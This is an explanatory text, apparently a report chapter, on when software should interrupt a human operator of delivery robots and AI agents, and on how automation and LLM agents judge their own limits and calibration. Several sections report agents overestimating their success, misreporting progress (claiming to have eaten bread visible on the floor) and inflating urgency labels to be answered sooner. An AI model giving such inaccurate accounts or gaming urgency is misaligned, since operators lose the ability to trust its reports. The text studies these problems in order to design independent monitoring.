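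Suppose the delivery operator has drawn half a detour for robot 3 when a question from robot 7 covers her map. If the half-drawn route is still there when she returns, with its last point highlighted, it can remind her what she was doing. If the software has reset the map, she has to remember unaided that she was planning a detour. A short warning before the question might also help by giving her time to note where she was. McFarlane cites work from 1991 in which such warnings were useful, but also a 1989 study by Gillie and Broadbent in which reviewing a task before an interruption did not reliably help people recover it. A marker on the map is the safer choice because it works even if she had no time to prepare.

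Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions in the middle of tasks such as adding, counting and reading. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) reports that the largest effects of interrupting people during a task were 27% more time on the task, twice as many errors and twice as much anxiety. It also cites studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to recover from an interruption. Laboratory experiments usually measure recovery times of seconds, but they stop timing at the first useful action, whereas office workers may turn to several other things before they return to the task.

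McFarlane cites research by Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1997) in which interruptions improved performance in some settings, though not on complex or demanding tasks. An operator with little to do may benefit from an occasional question.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment between two steps of a task. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. While they worked, a news item filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it. An experimenter watching remotely sent the item between two widely recognised steps (the predicted best moment), in the middle of a step (the predicted worst) or at a random time.

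Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. The students also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Random moments are the fairer comparison, because software that ignores timing interrupts at roughly random moments. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly the students resumed them, but the log recorded only whole seconds and could have missed a small effect.

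Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, found that people resumed a task faster when they were interrupted at a moment of low mental workload. They had used pupil size to measure workload at each boundary between steps, and they interrupted 12 people at the boundaries with the lowest and highest workload, or at random. People took 2.1 seconds to resume after an interruption at the lowest-workload boundary, 6.7 seconds at the highest and 5.7 seconds at a random moment. When people edited a document, the best moment came after the last edit, before they opened the save menu. The worst came between placing the cursor and starting to type, when they were presumably holding the new words in mind. Both moments are boundaries between steps, so a boundary is a good time to interrupt only if the person has nothing to remember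 for the next step.

If the delivery operator answers 30 requests an hour, resuming 3.6 seconds faster after each would save her only about two minutes an hour. The Detroit checklist is a better argument for waiting, because someone who has just finished a step has no half-finished step to forget.

In both experiments, a person picked the moments for interruption. Oasis, described in Iqbal and Bailey's 2010 article, does this automatically. It uses statistical models to detect breakpoints of three sizes from the user's actions, without a description of the task. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project for a media player is a coarse one. A program sending a notification specifies which size to wait for. Coarser breakpoints made interruptions less disruptive in Iqbal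 and Bailey's earlier experiments, but waiting for one usually takes longer.

Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, reported that their models detected breakpoints reasonably well but distinguished their sizes less well than expected. Software can therefore wait for any breakpoint more reliably than for a coarse one. Dispatch software can detect breakpoints more easily than Oasis can, because many of the operator's steps end with a button press, such as "send route", which shows that she has finished with that robot.

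### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

The software does not have to choose the moment by itself. McFarlane compared four arrangements, which he illustrated with a person who steers a drone while eight software agents search for information relevant to its mission. For the delivery operator, they would work like this:

| Arrangement | What happens when robot 7 has a question |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The question takes over her screen at once |
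| Negotiated | A brief signal announces it, and she decides when to open it |
| Mediated | Software estimates how busy she is and holds the question until her load falls |
| Scheduled | The question waits for a fixed time, such as the next quarter-hour |

McFarlane tested these interruption methods on 36 people with a video game. Players moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and each diplomat needed three catches. In each 4.5-minute trial, players also received 80 small tasks that involved matching shapes or colours. A matching task hid the game, which kept running, much as robots keep driving while the operator reads a message. The mediating software measured workload by counting the diplomats on the screen. The scheduled version delivered matching tasks every 25 seconds.

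| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Getting the matching tasks right | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Completing the matching tasks | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Doing the matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Switching between tasks as little as possible | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

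No arrangement was best on every measure. Players who controlled the timing of interruptions saved more diplomats but left more matching tasks undone. McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better. Of the 36 players, 17 liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last.

Players did badly at the game in the scheduled version because it kept them away from the game for too long at a time. Except under negotiation, they had to clear every waiting matching task before they could see the game again. About seven tasks built up in 25 seconds, and a diplomat needed all three catches within 14 seconds, so players could miss catches during a long absence. Delivering questions in batches would be similarly risky while the operator steers a robot by hand. But an incident report stays as she left it, so the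 experiment gives no reason to avoid batches while she is writing one.

People saved no more diplomats with mediation than with immediate interruption. A count of diplomats is a crude estimate of workload, and mediation might work better with a more accurate one. But McFarlane also points out that supervising the mediator is a new task for the person.

His observations also show how interruptions damage situation awareness. Some players seemed to keep the hidden game running in their heads and resumed almost at once. Others were briefly lost and had to work out from scratch what was happening. Some of them believed that fewer diplomats had jumped in the scheduled trials, when they had just not seen them jump. An operator who returns from a long message could likewise assume that nothing has happened, and a short list of changes would correct her.

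### Bounded deferral

Under negotiation a message can wait indefinitely, and mediation has the same weakness if the operator stays busy. Bounded deferral sets a limit:

1. Give each message a deadline according to its urgency.
2. If the operator is busy, hold the message until a breakpoint.
3. If no breakpoint comes before the deadline, deliver the message anyway.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), waited for the user to change from busy to free, a stricter condition than a breakpoint. They studied 113 Microsoft employees who set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. Over three days, the software recorded 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average and mostly ended within one or two minutes.

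The researchers then matched a week of two employees' email against their busy spells. With a four-minute limit, alerts during busy spells would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to 0 for the other. These figures were calculated from logs, so they show how many interruptions the method could avoid but not whether people would work better.

The average of 43 seconds slightly understates how long a message would wait. A message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long busy spell than in a short one. With a standard deviation of 52 seconds,

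mean wait = (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) / 86 ≈ 53 seconds

That is still short enough for most messages. A delivery operator who spends ten minutes on the phone with an angry customer would need longer limits or breakpoints within the call.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose the designer rates the harm of interrupting the operator now at 4 and the harm of interrupting her at a breakpoint at 1. The software predicts a breakpoint in 6 minutes. If each minute of delay adds d, the total harm of waiting is 1 + 6d.

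| Cost of delay per minute | Interrupt now | Wait for the breakpoint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 | Either |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | Interrupt |

In general, the software should wait if

d < (cost now − cost at the breakpoint) / expected wait

Here the break-even point is (4 − 1) / 6, or 0.5 a minute.

The software doesn't know exactly when the breakpoint will come. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, include that uncertainty. If the software waits until time t at the latest, the expected cost is

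W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

Here c is the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy, f(t) is the loss from a delay of t, and g(t) is the probability that she is still busy at t. The first term covers the cases in which the deadline arrives first, and the second covers those in which she becomes free earlier. If she has the same chance λ of becoming free in every minute, it pays to keep waiting as long as

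f′(t) < λc

The left side is the loss from another minute of delay. The right side is the chance that she becomes free in that minute, multiplied by the loss the software avoids if she does. In the example, λ is 1/6 and c is 3, which gives the same break-even point of 0.5.

If each minute of delay does the same harm, there is no reason to set a deadline. The software should either interrupt at once or wait until the operator is free, however long that takes. A deadline makes sense when delay becomes more harmful after some point. For example, suppose robot 7's battery is low. Each minute of delay does 0.2 units of harm for the first ten minutes, while a charging point is within reach, and 2 units after that.

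| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt now | 4.0 |
| Wait for a breakpoint, with no limit | 4.2 |
| Wait for a breakpoint, for at most ten minutes | 2.5 |

If there is a deadline, waiting is much better than interrupting the operator at once, although the message will still interrupt her at a bad moment in 19% of cases. Waiting is slightly worse if there is no deadline.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant chance. Someone who has already been on the phone for ten minutes may be in the middle of an unusually long call, so the software should recalculate as the busy spell goes on. The penalty for interrupting her may also be far higher than 4 when the deadline arrives, for example if she is steering another robot across a tram line. The robot then needs a safe action it can take without her.

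### Deadlines, expiry and stronger signals

For the delivery robots, a designer might begin with these settings:

| Message | Longest wait | When the software drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has stopped on a tram line | None | The robot has cleared the line |
| Customer's gate is locked | 3 minutes | Somebody opens the gate |
| Battery is low, charging point within reach | 10 minutes | The robot is charging |
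| Parcel label is unreadable | Until the robot is one street away | The robot finds the order in the records |
| Parcel delivered | Until the hourly summary | Never |

The last column matters because deferral makes information stale. If the software holds a question about a locked gate for three minutes, the customer may have opened the gate by then. An operator who then phones the customer wastes time and learns to distrust the next message. The software should check each message again just before delivering it, and drop or update it if it is out of date. If it can't check because the robot has lost its connection, the message should show when the robot last saw the gate.

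A message can also become more noticeable as its deadline approaches. McFarlane cites Obermayer and Nugent's (2000) guidelines for US Navy command systems. The guidelines match the strength of a signal to the importance of the alert and leave the final decision on timing to the user. An alert about a locked gate might first appear as a silent mark beside the robot on the map, then make a sound after three minutes. More stages would defeat the purpose, since each new signal is another interruption.

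An alert can be stronger without being larger. In a 1992 study by Storch, cited by McFarlane, on-screen messages disrupted people entering data more than phone calls or visitors did. A spoken message might similarly disturb the operator less than an on-screen one while she is watching a crossing.

### Batching

Routine messages can wait for one another, so that several cost the operator a single interruption. If messages arrive steadily and reading a batch interrupts her only once, the best interval between batches is

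√[2 × cost of one interruption / (messages per minute × cost of delay per minute)]

Shops use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. Suppose the robots send six routine messages an hour, or 0.1 a minute, and the penalty is 1 for an interruption at a breakpoint and 0.02 per message for each minute of delay. The best interval is then about 32 minutes, and a typical batch contains three messages. If the delay penalty rises to 0.2, the interval falls to ten minutes and a typical batch contains only one message, so batching achieves nothing. Batching therefore suits confirmations and statistics but not questions from robots that have stopped.

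*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main danger with AI agents is delaying an urgent decision by grouping it with other requests to reduce interruptions. A batch should therefore go out as soon as its earliest deadline arrives, and it should never include an urgent message.

### Actions that the agent should postpone

Agents can also reduce interruptions by timing the work that will need the operator. Suppose all ten robots leave the depot together and 12 minutes later reach a crossing that requires her approval. Ten questions arrive at once, and the robots wait an average of 6.75 minutes on the pavement, as they did in the heavy rain. If they leave 1.5 minutes apart, each question arrives just as she finishes the previous one. The average delay is the same, but the robots wait in the depot, where they block nobody, and the operator never faces a queue of ten.

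The same applies in an office. A coding agent that is ready to change the structure of a database may need decisions from its user if the change goes wrong halfway. If she is about to go into a meeting, the agent should prepare and test the change but start it only when she is back. Before starting, it should estimate whether the change is likely to require her input, when, and whether she will be available then. It should do the same before restarts, software updates and work that could trigger a dozen approval requests.

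In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) similarly propose forecasting workload peaks early enough to allocate people and equipment before they come. They based their guidelines on earlier research and two expert workshops, and have not tested them in operation. An agent that postpones too readily can also do harm, because if every robot avoids the operator's busy hour, the next hour will be worse.

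### Assistants that offer help unasked

A proactive assistant makes suggestions that nobody requested. Jin and colleagues distinguish these suggestions from questions about missing information and from decisions the user has to make, because each takes up the user's attention differently. A robot may be stuck until someone answers its question, but a programmer who doesn't read a suggestion loses only its possible benefit.

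Timing matters more because that benefit is uncertain. Suppose a coding assistant notices a possible bug. The warning has a 30% chance of being right, in which case it would save the programmer ten minutes, so the expected saving is three minutes. If an interruption in mid-sentence would lose her the equivalent of four minutes and one at a breakpoint would lose her one, the assistant should wait until she compiles the code or moves to another file. If she rewrites the function in the meantime, it should drop the suggestion. Pu and colleagues examined this trade-off between useful support and disruption for AI programming assistants in 2025.

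*Calm Agent*, published in November 2026, proposes that agents should mostly stay at the edge of the user's attention. In Orvlet, the prototype, each running task appears as a small label at the side of the screen, with its status and one main control. The label becomes semi-transparent after three seconds without activity. If the agent lacks essential information, its question appears at the edge of the screen without moving the cursor into a reply box, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. The user can also check or adjust a task at any time without rereading an old conversation.

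This is close to McFarlane's negotiated arrangement and probably shares the weakness he measured, that people leave things undone. Orvlet's examples include background music, clocks and share prices, for which a late answer does little harm. Jin and colleagues did not test the prototype on users, and they list coordinating requests from several tasks as an open problem. For robots, the quiet label would need a deadline. It would still be useful before the deadline, because a visible count of held messages lets the operator see whether a silent robot is waiting for her.

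### Pile-ups and inflated urgency

Messages deferred to the same breakpoint arrive together. If the operator spends 12 minutes on a call while the robots send 30 requests an hour, six requests will be waiting when she hangs up, and answering them will take her nine minutes. Deferral delays this work but does not reduce it. If the software shows all six requests at once, it ends the quiet moment it was waiting for before she has read any of them.

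It helps to show the operator one request at a time, starting with the one that would be worst to delay. McFarlane noticed that some players who opened the queue of matching tasks felt obliged to empty it, even when they were free to return to the game. An operator who feels obliged to empty a queue of requests stops watching the robots that are still moving.

His mediating software also had a rule to keep the queue short. It interrupted at once if no more than one diplomat was on the screen. With two diplomats, it interrupted when more than two matching tasks were waiting; with three, when more than four were; and with four or more, when more than six were. As the queue grew, the software interrupted at worse moments. The delivery software could likewise release one request between two parts of a long incident report instead of holding all six until the end.

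This method depends on accurate urgency labels, but agents or their developers have a reason to exaggerate, because urgent messages get answered sooner. Suppose one message in ten is truly urgent. If agents label all of those and half of the others as urgent, the label is right only 18% of the time. The operator then has good reason to ignore it, and a robot on a tram line waits as long for an answer as one with an unreadable parcel label.

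One remedy is to have software, rather than the sender, label each message's urgency. In Horvitz and colleagues' email system, a classifier scored each message. The user decided which scores counted as low, medium or high urgency and how long each class could wait, and the system forecast how many interruptions per hour those settings would cause. The classifier made some mistakes, but unlike a sender, it had no messages of its own to promote. Shared software could likewise calculate the urgency of each robot's message from facts such as where the robot has stopped and how long its battery will last.

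If agents have to set their own urgency labels, the software could limit each one to a few urgent messages a day, with exceptions for immediate danger. It can also compare the labels with what happened afterwards. If a robot's "urgent" questions about locked gates often wait five minutes without harm, the software can give the next one a longer deadline.

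## Detecting that the automation is near its limits

Software can safely delay a low-battery message for ten minutes only if it can predict that the robot will stay within reach of a charging point for that long. This requires measuring the robot's margin, which is the distance between the robot's current state and a performance limit. How to measure the margin depends on the kind of limit.

A physical limit is the most that a machine can do with its motor, battery or sensors. A robot whose parts all work can still leave the conditions its designers planned for, such as when snow hides the kerbs. It may also lack the competence for a task, such as getting through a revolving door, even with a full battery on a dry day.

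### Time to a physical limit

If the automation approaches a physical limit gradually, a designer can calculate

time to limit = remaining margin / rate of loss

Suppose ice is building up on a wing, and the autopilot is using 40% of its control authority to keep the aircraft level. If its correction grows by 2 percentage points a second, it will use up the remaining 60 points in 30 seconds. Another autopilot might already be using 80% of its authority, but if its correction grows by only 0.1 points a second, it has 200 seconds left. A display that showed only the authority in use would make the second aircraft look more urgent, even though the first will reach its limit sooner.

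Sometimes the limit moves too. Suppose a robot has 24% of its charge left, uses 0.5 points a minute and needs 14% to get back to the charging point. If it stays at a constant distance from the charging point as it drives, its margin of 10 points lasts 20 minutes. If it drives directly away from the charging point, every minute out adds a minute to the trip back, so the margin lasts only 10 minutes. For a camera, the margin is how far it can see minus the distance the robot needs to stop. If the robot needs 3 metres and rain cuts the view from 20 metres to 5, the margin falls from 17 metres to 2.

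Noise affects the rate more than the margin. If each reading of the autopilot's correction has a typical error of 1 point, two readings taken a second apart give a rate with a typical error of 1.4 points a second. A true rate of 2 could easily be measured as 0.6 or 3.4, which would make the forecast 100 seconds or 18 seconds. Readings ten seconds apart narrow the forecast to between 28 and 32 seconds.

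However, a longer interval makes the software slower to detect that the loss is speeding up. Suppose the rate has risen steadily from 0 to 2 points a second over the last ten seconds. The average over that time is 1 point a second, so the formula gives 60 seconds. If the rate keeps rising this way, the autopilot has about 16 seconds left. A designer can calculate the remaining time over both a short and a long interval and treat a large difference between the results as a reason for caution.

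No interval helps with a sudden failure, such as a motor burning out, because the margin drops to zero at once and the formula might have shown no problem a second earlier. The software should therefore also compare the margin with the largest sudden loss the machine has to survive. For example, if a gust can demand 30 points of control authority, a margin of 25 is too small even when it isn't shrinking.

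The software can use its own plan to predict some sudden demands. A robot with a dragging wheel may use a steady 60% of its motor's power on flat pavement. If the steep kerb 200 metres ahead needs another 50 percentage points, the robot will fail there, so the time to limit is the time it takes to reach the kerb.

It matters which moment the software counts down to. McDermott and colleagues describe Auto-GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. The system counts down to the last moment when it can still pull up, rather than to the impact. The delivery robot's equivalent is the last side street where it can still turn around.

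### Conditions outside the design

Designers can declare the conditions in which the automation should work and have software compare them with current conditions. McDermott and colleagues give the example of an automatic landing system certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. At 12 knots it may still land safely, but nobody has shown that it will. Performance can also decline well inside the declared range. In another of their examples, a targeting system is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% in rain, so its error rate is three and a half times as high in rain.

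Many conditions are left out of a specification because nobody thinks to state them. A route planner may rely on the assumptions that the map is current, that the wheels grip and that the parcel stays where the customer put it. Assumption-alignment tracking, a method developed by Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, turns such assumptions into checks that run while the robot works. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes each check as a yes-or-no test of whether an assumption essential to the task still holds. To test whether the wheels grip, for example, the robot could compare how far its wheels have turned with how far its camera shows it has moved.

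Israelsen and colleagues point out that a complex agent can rest on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. Even knowing that an assumption has been violated doesn't tell an operator whether the agent will fail. In their running example, a delivery vehicle has to reach its destination without being caught by pursuers. It may succeed despite a bad plan because the pursuers' vehicle breaks down.

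More checks also produce more false alarms. If a robot runs 50 independent checks and each raises a false alarm on 1% of trips, about 40% of trips will have at least one. The delivery company could reduce false alarms by recording which checks failed on past trips and how those trips ended, then alerting the operator only to the failures that tended to precede trouble.

A robot that compares its predictions with what happens can detect some conditions that nobody listed. If it expects to cross a square in 40 seconds and takes 70, something is different, perhaps ice, a crowd or a soft tyre. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, and it works only once the robot is in the square.

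### Judging competence before, during and after a task

Israelsen and colleagues prefer to have an agent examine its whole decision process. Their framework, factorised machine self-confidence, splits the assessment into five factors:

| Factor | What the agent assesses | Sign of trouble for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with intent | Whether it has understood what the user wants | "Leave it round the back" fits two doors |
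| Model and data validity | Whether its model matches the real world | It keeps arriving later than predicted |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning method is good enough for the task | It had time to compare only a few routes |
| Expected outcome | Whether its plan is likely to give acceptable results | Even the best route often misses the deadline |
| Past experience | How it has done on similar tasks | It has been stuck in this courtyard twice |

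Assessing the factors separately is useful because they call for different responses. A robot with a poor plan may only need more computing time, whereas one that has misunderstood the address needs the operator's help. The factors also affect each other. A more detailed model of the streets may be more realistic, but the planner needs more computing to find an equally good route with it.

An agent can estimate the outcome of a task beforehand by simulating the task many times. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, a 2022 study, a robot ran 100 simulations and compared the results with a minimum acceptable reward. It then reported its confidence in reaching its goal to its human partner as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good".

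The calculation uses two averages over all the simulations. U is the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, with failures counted as zero, and L is the average amount by which they fall short, with successes counted as zero. One way to put them on a scale from −1 to 1 is

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated deliveries beat the minimum by 10 points and the other 20 miss it by 20. Then U is 8, L is 4 and the score is 0.33, which counts as "good" on the study's scale. If the same 20 deliveries miss by 40 points, the score drops to 0, or "fair", even though the robot fails no more often. The score's weakness is that all the simulations share one model. If that model leaves out ice, the robot's confidence will still be rated "good" on an icy morning.

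Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations for only two factors, the expected outcome and solver quality. Alignment and past experience are harder to quantify. For example, a robot that has delivered to 500 houses needs a rule for deciding which of them resemble the next one before it can use that experience.

Operators can supply some of this evidence. In the competence-aware systems of Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues, an agent learns from a person's feedback, such as approvals and overrides, how much independence it should have in each kind of situation. For example, a robot might ask before crossing a certain type of junction until it can predict that the operator will approve. How soon that happens should depend on the amount of evidence. A simple estimate is

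(approvals + 1) / (requests + 2)

This gives 75% after two approvals out of two, and 91% after 19 out of 20. But if the operator has been approving requests without reading them, the robot learns her habit of approving and gains independence without evidence that its decisions are good.

The agent can update its forecast during a task as results come in. Afterwards, it can assess what it achieved, which can show the operator what needs repair and improve the next forecast. A 2022 survey of metrics by Norton and colleagues separates the quality of a robot's self-assessment from how well the robot communicates that assessment and how well people understand it. For example, a robot may correctly estimate a 70% chance of success but report it as "good" confidence, which the operator takes to mean 95%.

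### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual rate of success. Suppose the delivery robots state their confidence before each of 100 trips:

| Stated confidence | Trips | Successful trips | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 points |

The robots are overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, define as

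ECE = Σ (share of reports in the group) × |actual success rate − mean stated confidence|

Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 20, or 11 points.

A well-calibrated forecast is useful to the operator only if it also discriminates, meaning that it gives higher confidence to successes than to failures. The robots succeed on 75 of the 100 trips, so if they stated 75% every time, their calibration error would be zero, but the operator couldn't tell which trips to watch. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The robots in the table score 0.76.

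Overconfidence is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish likely successes from likely errors. With data from enough past trips, the software can convert a stated confidence of 80% to 60%. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need such a correction before they can be treated as probabilities. The correction holds only while the tasks and the software stay similar, so it needs checking after every update.

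### How well AI agents predict their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were formatted suitably. The models could also learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Agents have a harder problem because they must predict the result of many steps.

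Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar, a failure cost a dollar, and the model could solve about half of the tasks. After learning from its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious in general but no better at predicting which tasks it would solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

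The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates. A rule for when to ask the operator has the same weakness, because an overconfident agent will ask too rarely even if the designer chooses the threshold well.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success, either partway through or after seeing the finished code.

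| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the agent was going to succeed or fail. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points before a success and 38 before a failure, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have gone off slightly more readily when the agent was going to succeed. The finished code then raised the estimates again, perhaps because it looked plausible.

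Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked agents for an estimate after every step of a software task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident over the task, and only GPT-4o, of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The results may differ because these agents judged their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used separate reviewers. *Uncertainty Decomposition* suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The studies also used different models and tasks. A designer shouldn't treat rising or falling confidence as a sign of progress or trouble without testing it on the agent being used.

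More recent models still overestimate their progress. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published tests of eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier step, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. In the last third of a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. These errors also carried over into their forecasts of how much they would finish. When a model changed its forecast after wrongly reporting progress, the forecast rose by 31 points on average and its accuracy fell by 27.

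The models differed greatly in how informative their confidence was. For reports of current progress, the AUROC was 0.93 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Checking the least confident reports first could therefore help an operator supervising Terra, but would help little with Gemini. The eight models tested did not include the strongest of the time, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and results from a simulated kitchen may not apply to office work.

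*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores that agents predicted for themselves on long, specialised tasks with the scores they achieved. The agents were overconfident on average. Their predictions were more accurate when they had more information about the task, particularly when it included the protocol, but more reasoning had almost no effect.

Training can help too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step according to

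reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is its stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent earns most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns an average of 0.76, while stating 90% earns 0.67. In simulated household tasks, the training cut the calibration error from 42 points to below 12 without reducing the agent's success rate.

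The trained agent mostly learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, so its confidence is more useful for deciding whether to give it a task than for warning the operator halfway through. In a related experiment with recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the number of steps and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. A designer should try simple predictors like this before training an agent to report its confidence.

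### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent can also fail because it doesn't recognise that it lacks a fact. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. On this version of the test, which the company launched in October 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

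Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Excluding partial answers, about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Suppose another model answers only 40% of the questions correctly, gives wrong answers to just 4% of the rest, and declines the others. Only 6% of the answers it gives are wrong, but it leaves more than half of the questions for the operator. Which model is better for her depends on how much time she has and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The test also covers only factual recall, so a low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that an agent will detect when a long task is going wrong.

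### Failures without any internal sign

Failures are hardest to detect when all of the agent's own evidence looks normal. Suppose a delivery robot's camera freezes on an image of an empty pavement. The robot detects no obstacle, and every check that relies on the image passes. The robot's confidence estimate won't reveal the fault, because it is based on the same image.

Agents sometimes overlook evidence they have. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, an agent that had to clean a stain picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and the agent reported no change, again with 99% confidence. Another agent dropped a piece of bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed. The agents received text records of what they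 were holding and how hungry they were. A few lines of code comparing those records before and after each step could have caught both mistakes.

To detect a frozen camera on a robot, a monitor needs its own source of information. The dispatch software could compare the robot's reported position with a satellite fix, or check whether the image stayed the same while the wheels were turning. Running a software agent's finished code against tests the agent did not write serves the same purpose.

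An outside monitor adds less if it misses the same failures as the agent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 robot deliveries fail and the robots detect 35 of those failures, leaving 15 silent failures. A monitor that detects 80% of these would find 12, but one that relies on the same map and camera as the robots might find only three. If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 5% of the successful deliveries, somebody has to deal with about 48 false alarms, four for every silent failure that even the better monitor finds.

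A second AI model may be a less independent check than it seems. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict task outcomes in advance, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Reviewers were also overconfident about code that another company's model had written. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of success if they all rely on the same superficial signs.

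Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a certain identifier, and its one-line change failed. A standard reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. Across all tasks, this instruction cut the calibration error from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at more than twice the cost per review. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad code alike, and a simple correction based on past results reduced the calibration error to 1 point. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered confidence more for bad code than for good, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

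The operator also monitors the agent from outside, but people are poor at watching for rare failures, so the National Academies call for methods that help detect situations an AI system was not trained to handle. One practical safeguard is to require evidence of success that the agent can't produce itself, such as a code that the customer enters on receiving a parcel from a delivery robot. Even if the robot has recorded the delivery as correct, a missing code shows that something is wrong.

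Where no such evidence exists, the company can check a random sample of the tasks that agents reported as successful. If two of 100 failed, the best estimate is that 2% of reported successes are silent failures. If none failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A rate that high may be acceptable for misplaced parcels, but for medicine the company would need a much larger sample or a check on every delivery.

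## Warning the operator before a limit is reached

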